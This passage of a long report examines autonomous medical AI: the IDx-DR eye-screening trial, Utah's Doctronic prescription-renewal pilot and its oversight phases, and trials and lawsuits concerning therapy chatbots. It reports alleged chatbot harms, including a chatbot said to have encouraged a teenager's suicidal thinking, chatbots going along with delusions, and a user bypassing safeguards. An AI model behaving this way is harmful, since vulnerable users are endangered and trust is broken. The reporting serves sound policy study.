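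Four histories are too few to test five explanations, especially when the outcomes are already known. Countries also differ in ways that could produce the same pattern. Swedish regions run and pay for health care, so a region that saves therapists' time keeps the benefit. An American insurer may pay for a treatment and then lose the patient to a competitor before the treatment saves it any money. Swedish public finance may therefore explain some of guided ICBT's success, and American apps might have done better in a system like Sweden's.

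Successful services also leave better records. The Stockholm clinic and MindSpot have published their results for years, while a clinic that closes after a pilot may publish nothing. Greenhalgh and colleagues found few studies of why people abandon complex innovations or how services last. Failures, such as the clinic in southern Sweden whose successful internet treatment did not last, would be the best test of whether a responsible clinician and good results are enough for a service to be accepted.

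## What has happened where AI was allowed to act without a clinician?

Telemedicine and guided ICBT kept a clinician responsible for each patient, but two American programs have let software make a decision that used to need a doctor. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026 under a state waiver. IDx-DR's maker had to complete a clinical trial before selling it, while Utah is gathering most of its evidence on Doctronic from the patients who use it.

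### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Guidelines advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations, but many don't. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded IDx to bring the examination into family doctors' offices. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells its product as LumineticsCore.

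A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye with a special camera. The software checks that the pictures are clear enough, then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. The software does not learn from new patients, so it changes only when the company releases a new version.

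*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who did not see the software's results, judged each patient from more detailed images. The researchers could compare the software's result with the specialists' judgement for 819 patients.

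| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The test detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 90%. Both results exceeded the goals set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

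How often a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 73% of the patients the software referred had the disease (173 of 238). Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% have it, the same test would catch about 87 of the 100 with the disease and wrongly refer about 94 of the 900 without it. Fewer than half of the referrals would be correct. That may be acceptable for a screening test, since a specialist examines everyone it refers. The 25 patients with the disease whom the software missed in the trial are a bigger concern, because they might not have another test for a year.

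Abràmoff's company paid for the trial, but the independent reading centre and the goals set in advance limited its influence over the result. The accuracy figures are eight years old and don't show what AI can do now. IDx-DR is still a useful precedent because its maker tested it on one fixed decision, against an outside standard, before selling it.

### Liability and payment for the eye test

IDx promised to take responsibility for the software's misdiagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. The promise covers the software's reading of the photographs, so a family doctor who ignores a positive result can still be at fault. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance.

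The test can also be billed under a code for automated retinal analysis, 92229, which took effect in January 2021. Medicare set a national price of about $45 in 2022. The American Diabetes Association's treatment standards now accept FDA-authorised AI for retinopathy screening, as long as patients who need a specialist can see one promptly.

Later randomised trials tested whether the software improved access to care. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, studied 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI test at a diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. But of the 25 with a positive AI result, only 16 (64%) then saw a specialist.

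Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) ran another trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. On days when the AI's results decided which patients with diabetes needed to see the specialist, specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour, versus 1.14 on other days. Neither trial measured whether patients kept their sight.

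Although IDx-DR had a supporting guideline, a price and a company that accepted liability, few American clinics used it in the first years after it gained a billing code. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only 15,097 claims for automated retinal analysis by June 2023, including claims for competing products. The database did not cover every insurer, so the true number was higher, but more than 38 million Americans have diabetes. Use may have been low because a clinic has to buy a camera, find staff time and see enough patients with diabetes to make a $45 fee worthwhile.

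### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which the state temporarily waives some rules so that companies can test products under supervision. Doctronic, a New York company with a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits, applied to use its AI for prescription renewals. Its proposal cited its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and the two treatment plans matched in 99.2%. The study did not test renewals of long-term medicines. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence before launch limited.

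The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals. It would also not discipline a doctor who had not dealt with the patient and was named on a renewal only because the AI had issued it. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the named prescriber is a Doctronic physician, so a prescription can name a doctor who made no decision about it and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it.

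The waiver did not remove patients' right to sue. Doctronic also had to cover any claims against the state offices that arose from the pilot. It could not sell patients' data or use it commercially, even with names removed. That restriction would have ruled out an arrangement like Crisis Text Line's licence to Loris.ai. Either side could end the agreement at any time.

A state cannot waive federal law, and the FDA oversees software that makes medical decisions. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell a reporter whether they had asked the FDA for permission (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

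### How the AI renews a prescription

A renewal costs the patient $4 and follows these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
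3. A chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. The list of about 190 medicines includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and patients have to see a clinician periodically.

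The agreement sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

*Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, describes the first phase as 250 requests "in each group of medicines", but the signed agreement says the first 250 patients overall. The list has at least nine groups, so 250 in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act first. With 250 patients spread over about 190 medicines, doctors might review only one or two renewals of many drugs, and none of some.

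The state can change the review plan in writing. Reaching 250 patients does not automatically start phase two, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the AI must first show consistent safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the signed agreement's.

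### Results from January to September 2026

After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctors still had to authorise every prescription renewal. When they disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the possible harm as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

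In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

For every 100 requests it assessed, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these, the second accepted about four more, and neither accepted the remaining two. The AI declined to renew the other 28. Doctors who reviewed the cases it had referred for clinical reasons agreed with 69% of those referrals and thought the rest were too cautious.

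Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but that figure counts one approval out of two as agreement. The 91% figure is closer to what most readers would understand by "agreement". The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the AI's proposal using the information it had collected. They might have found more problems if they had questioned the patients themselves.

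In October, KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had given the state, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 (at most about a quarter). In 13 cases, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI about safety.

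"Completed" most likely means that the AI took a request all the way to a renewal instead of passing it to a doctor or stopping earlier. It cannot mean that the AI acted alone in every case, because doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot. An uncompleted request is not necessarily a mistake. The patient may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list, and stopping may have been the safe choice. The May figure of 72% probably left out requests that ended before the AI could assess them, which would explain why it is so much higher.

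The 13 flagged cases are hard to turn into a rate without knowing how many renewals doctors reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the rate would be about 2.2%, and with fewer reviews it would be higher. In the May results, neither doctor approved about 3% of recommended renewals, a similar share. These were disagreements, and nobody has reported that any of them harmed a patient. Doctronic says the pilot has had no adverse events. In October, 10 volunteer clinicians were checking the company's figures for the state.

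### How much safety 250 cases can show

The "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on how common a problem could be when a study has found no cases of it. Suppose each renewal has the same chance, p, of harming the patient. The chance that n renewals all cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible p to be the value that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3 ÷ n when n is large.

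If none of the first 250 cases caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or about 1.2%. After 1,250 harmless cases, it could still be about 0.24%, or 240 patients in every 100,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without harm. A small pilot can detect common failures, but serious drug reactions may be too rare to appear in it.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice any harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it learns about, but a patient who had a bleed and went to hospital might never tell the company. The calculation assumes, too, that later patients and medicines will resemble the earlier ones. In phase one, doctors can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a harmless first phase shows only that the AI and the doctors were safe together. The doctors' corrections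 are better evidence of how the AI would do alone.

Changing the software would weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines where doctors had found it too cautious. This could help patients who need their medicine, but the old results would not show whether the new version also approved dangerous renewals more often. An upgrade to the eating disorders chatbot Tessa had already made an earlier trial a poor guide to its safety.

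### The licensing board's objection

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said its members learned about the pilot from the news. In a letter the state dates to April 20, 11 of the 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They were concerned about side effects and drug interactions, and about financial motives overriding their duty to protect patients. Smith, speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the board had in effect been informed that it had no say.

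Doctors also use the end of a prescription as a reason to see the patient. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's health has changed and the old medicine may no longer be appropriate. A chatbot can ask about changes, but it cannot take a patient's blood pressure or notice a symptom the patient does not mention. But some patients cannot get an appointment and may stop taking a medicine they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Nobody has yet shown that the pilot reduces missed medication.

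The state refused to suspend the pilot. In its reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the usual standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. It offered to share results with the board and consult it about later pilots, but objected that the members should have acted through a public meeting. The safety argument was sound for phase one but did not address the board's concern about the later phases, when the AI would act first.

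Utah's board could only advise the department, whereas the Texas Medical Board had been able to write rules against Teladoc. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, later said it had set up a joint working group with the board. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, defended the choice of medicines as "very conservative" and said the company had left out all injectable drugs for safety, though it hopes to add some later.

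### What the AI cannot see

Surescripts shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026) pointed out that the public documents did not show that the AI had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The paper concluded, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

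The state had acknowledged this gap in its memorandum of May 6, and argued that other forms of care have a similar problem. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, usually for up to 30 days, and telehealth doctors often renew medicines without a patient's full record. But the state accepted that the comparison had limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic treats.

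The office considered requiring access to a patient's health record or a free video visit before a renewal. Because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, it recommended only that Doctronic offer these options early on and record why patients refused them. It argued that the list already left out medicines that needed routine laboratory monitoring, although the list did include levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that doctors monitor with blood tests.

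The same memorandum also proposed that Doctronic remove flecainide, a medicine for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list and require current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients taking those drugs would start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. State officials made these proposals after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, so professional opposition improved the safeguards even though it did not stop the pilot.

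### Malpractice cover for an AI

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Such a policy can pay compensation to a patient, but it does not establish whether the company was at fault. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, said courts had not worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because nobody had brought the question before them. She considered most of the medicines in the pilot low-risk.

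Doctronic's terms of service could have made a claim against the company difficult. According to the state's memorandum, the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship. The state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer entirely and no longer applying the other two terms to prescription renewals. IDx, by contrast, had promised from the start to take responsibility for its software's mistakes.

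Jaiswal and colleagues compared the pilot with an ordinary renewal, where a patient can identify the doctor, the licensing board and the malpractice insurer. With Doctronic, responsibility might fall on the developer, a doctor who had reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. They reported that those terms required individual arbitration, which would keep a dispute out of court. The state had also excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, although the company had to log the AI's decisions. A patient with a legal right to compensation could therefore struggle to enforce it.

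### Utah's other pilots

The 12-month term of Doctronic's agreement ended in October 2026, and the company could request one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still operating on December 1.

By then, Utah had approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, including common antidepressants. Legion's AI cannot renew antipsychotics, and it must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a doctor agreement rate above 98% for the AI's first 250 decisions and above 99% for the next 1,000. Under its own agreement, Doctronic had to measure this rate but did not have to reach a minimum. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's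 first standard, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that they cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually work without human review. A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because, with a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the medicine. Mello had warned in the spring that approving one use of AI could quickly lead to much broader use.

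The new pilots have stronger links to established medicine. Utah signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two of the state's main health systems, to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). In March, Stanford Law School had criticised the lack of any plan to evaluate Doctronic independently.

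### Proposals to license AI

On November 24, Utah's AI office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. It would allow AI to act before a clinician's review only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician considered each decision before it reached the patient and could change it. Checking a sample or reviewing decisions afterwards would not count, so the reviews in the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would not meet this standard.

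The draft would also treat anyone who controls such a system, including the developer and anyone else who can configure it or switch it off, as a health care provider. A patient could recover the full damages from any one of them. This would largely solve the problem of divided responsibility that Jaiswal and colleagues described, but a hospital that configured the software might also become liable for it. The office has invited comments and may change the text.

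Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed licensing AI medical services directly. Two policy groups have written model bills for states to copy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* distinguishes AI that works under a clinician's supervision from "fully autonomous" AI, which could diagnose or prescribe without a person supervising each case. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would set rules for liability, insurance and billing codes, partly to give investors more certainty. It compares the plan to how telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained acceptance in medicine through supervised practice.

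If an AI needed a licence, a regulator could require it to pass tests before treating patients, and could later suspend the licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to a non-human. He and other experts did not oppose AI prescribing, but wanted standards as demanding as those for doctors. Software is harder to license than doctors in one respect, because a company can change it overnight and a single fault can then affect every patient who uses it. Regulators would have to decide which changes required a new test.

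Medicare may begin paying for autonomous AI care before these questions are settled. In October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill that would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own. Comments were due December 1.

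## How far has AI therapy come towards acceptance?

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists the medicines its AI may renew and the reviews doctors must carry out. Therapy by generative AI, which composes its own replies, has mostly spread without such an agreement. Millions of people discuss their mental health with chatbots, and some trials have had good results. But by December 2026 AI therapy did not clearly show any of the five signs of acceptance: guideline recommendation, regular payment, professional rules, settled liability and routine referral.

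### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began building Therabot in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. They trained it on imagined conversations between therapists and patients, written in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) describes the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot.

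The trial enrolled 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They qualified by reporting their own symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although Dartmouth's announcement described them as diagnosed. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to immediate access to Therabot and 104 to an eight-week waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four.

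After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. Effect sizes at four and eight weeks were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about eating and weight. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

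Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy" in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on other studies. Therabot's effect on depression was close to the average that Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapies tested against waiting lists, but such trials usually show larger effects than trials that compare therapy with usual care. Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% fall in depressive symptoms, also includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

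Jacobson personally monitored every message in the Therabot trial, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff corrected the chatbot about once for every 2,000. Although that rate is low, staff stepped in often relative to the number of users. At the same rate per user, a service with 100,000 users would need staff to step in about 26,000 times in eight weeks.

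The trial therefore tested a chatbot monitored by an expert. Michael Heinz, its first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say whether it would ever reach the market.

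### Trials with harder comparisons

Later researchers have compared chatbots with group therapy, a workbook and ChatGPT, and some have done without a person reading the messages.

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Human oversight | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 American adults | Waiting list | A researcher monitored every message | Better than the waiting list |
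| Kai | 977 Israeli students | Group therapy; waiting list | Clinicians reviewed flagged conversations | Better than the waiting list, not clearly better than group therapy |
| Limbic Care | 540 American adults | Digital workbook | No therapist | About the same as the workbook |
| ChatMind | 147 English-speaking adults | ChatGPT; no treatment | None; software directed users to helplines | Better than no treatment, about the same as ChatGPT |

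*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which assigned distressed students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy or a waiting list, and followed them for three more months. Kai did better than both alternatives on anxiety, by about two points on a 21-point scale. More than half of that difference came from anxiety rising by about 1.2 points in each of the other groups, while it fell by only 0.9 points among Kai's users.

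Group therapy, in groups of about 20 students, reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so it is a weak stand-in for good human therapy. Kai was also available at any hour, whereas the groups met once a week. Kai's advantage in anxiety lasted through the follow-up, but only 64% of students completed that assessment. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports similar results for 995 students in what appears to be the same trial, so the two papers should count as one test.

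Kai kept its users much longer than the ordinary apps Baumel and colleagues studied, with 61% still active in week 12. Academic credit for taking part may explain some of this. The loneliest students spent about twice as long with Kai as the least lonely (124 minutes a week against 61), and anxiety tended to improve more in lonelier students. Shoshani and colleagues warned that heavy reliance on a chatbot could discourage people from seeking human company.

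The Limbic Care trial is more informative about what the AI adds. In the trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, one group received an app that taught CBT exercises through conversation, and the other received a workbook with the same exercises as static text. Over six weeks, app users opened the material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long with it. Symptoms fell by a similar amount in both groups. People who chose the app's guided conversations improved more, but they may already have been more motivated.

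ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, had no clear advantage over a general chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked one group to complete nine ChatMind sessions in three weeks and another to talk to ChatGPT nine times about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no treatment, the effect sizes for depression were 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither significantly improved anxiety or well-being. The groups had only 44 and 60 people, so the trial could have missed a modest difference between the chatbots. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session. Participants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

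In the longest follow-up, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among pregnant women and new mothers over a year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports the same result, apparently from the same trial. The average includes any women who hardly used the chatbot.

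*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Ash, another therapy chatbot, which also followed people for up to a year. Some of the researchers worked for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Among the 299 American adults studied, depression had improved by an effect size of 0.93 by ten weeks, but there was no control group, and the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responding.

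Pooled results are more modest than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten trials and almost none (0.03) for anxiety across eight. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found an effect on anxiety of 0.28 against passive controls, such as waiting lists, and 0.18 against active ones. AI-based chatbots had a smaller effect on anxiety (0.16) than rule-based ones (0.33). Neither difference was statistically significant, but these results are no evidence that generative AI has already made chatbots better at treating anxiety.

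### Use before approval

Many people were already using AI chatbots for their mental health before these results came out. In November 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, cited research in which 37% of adults had "used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing". The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) does not name the research, but the number and wording match a 2025 poll of about 2,000 people that the company Censuswide ran for the charity Mental Health UK.

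That wording is broad enough to include both someone who once asked ChatGPT for tips on sleeping better and someone who confides in it every night. Surveys that ask a narrower question get lower figures. When researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, 13.1% said yes, and 92.7% of those found the advice helpful. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates from about 25% to 50%, but some of these come from surveys that included only people who already used chatbots.

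People often turn to chatbots because they are easy to reach, feel private and do not seem to judge. Therabot's users wrote to it more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. Some people use general chatbots in a crisis. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. It used its own automatic classifiers, which could miss people in distress and flag people who were not.

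### What researchers know about harm

In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues collected 119 articles on possible harms from chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Many of the articles warn that chatbots may give false information, mishandle a crisis or agree too readily with a user's harmful beliefs. Diel and colleagues found little evidence of how often these failures happen in real conversations about mental health, or how often they make someone worse.

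The main reason is how researchers have studied the problem. Of 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented patients or standard questions. Such tests can show that a chatbot is capable of a dangerous reply, but not whether a real person would ignore it or act on it. They also usually start a new conversation each time, even though replies can get worse as a conversation goes on. Many tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are now mostly of historical interest.

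Research on dependence has a different weakness. People who rely heavily on chatbots tend to be lonelier and more depressed, but loneliness may have led them to the chatbot. A study of 3,843 adolescents supports that explanation, because anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned type of use had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

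Evidence on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions, is thinner still. Diel and colleagues found seven articles, six of them purely conceptual. In the seventh, researchers fed chatbots increasingly delusional messages and found them more likely to go along with a delusion when the user only hinted at it.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The treatment trials cannot show this either because they are too small to detect rare harms, as were the early phases of Utah's pilot. A serious harm that affected one user in 10,000 would probably not have appeared among the 329 students assigned to Kai. Panellists quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots were probably harming people but nobody could measure how much. They also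 noted that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly to people who disclose distress and direct them to reliable sources of help.

### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known cases of alleged harm involve general or companion chatbots, not products sold as therapy. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

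Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had bypassed its safeguards, violating its terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Diel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that courts had not yet ruled on the claims in such lawsuits.

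Liability for AI therapy is therefore unsettled. A settlement compensates a family, but it sets no precedent for other companies or their insurers to rely on. A judgment against OpenAI would not establish what a company owes users of a product designed for therapy, for which a court might expect a higher standard of care.

### The arguments from access and safety

Supporters of AI therapy start from the shortage of therapists. Jacobson said that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waiting times for mental health services average more than three months. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, trials that compare AI therapy with a waiting list are useful even if they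 exaggerate the benefit. Delaying AI therapy until the evidence is complete would also leave some people without help that might have worked.

Critics reply that researchers have tested chatbots least on the people most likely to come to harm. The Kai trial excluded people who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, the Limbic Care trial excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Good average results in those groups are weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect a suicidal teenager. Heinz pointed out that the flexibility that makes generative AI effective also makes it risky, because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". Someone who feels somewhat better after using a chatbot might also put off seeing a professional who would recognise a serious illness.

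Much depends on what users would do without the chatbot. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, which supports the argument from access, but the trial did not establish how many would have sought a therapist later. It also depends on whether a service can afford human backup. Kai's software flagged worrying messages for licensed clinicians, who could contact the user. That takes much less staff time than reading every message, but clinicians can respond only to what the software flags, and it could easily miss a delusion that a user only hints at. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the researchers' warning that generative AI can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

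### What therapists trust

Some therapists are open to AI. Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 American therapists in early 2025 for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. Some used generative AI to draft notes or write worksheets for clients, and one used it to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish. Three had used it for their own emotional support.

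The therapists trusted AI for low-stakes tasks as long as they kept what the researchers call a "hand on the wheel". Their trust fell when someone else decided how to use the AI, when a task needed clinical judgement, or when the AI threatened to replace the human relationship. They wanted to remain the person who interpreted what a client meant and who was ethically responsible for the treatment, so having a clinician check the output was not enough. They also distrusted the companies' commercial motives, worried about pressure from insurers, and lacked clear rules from their organisations.

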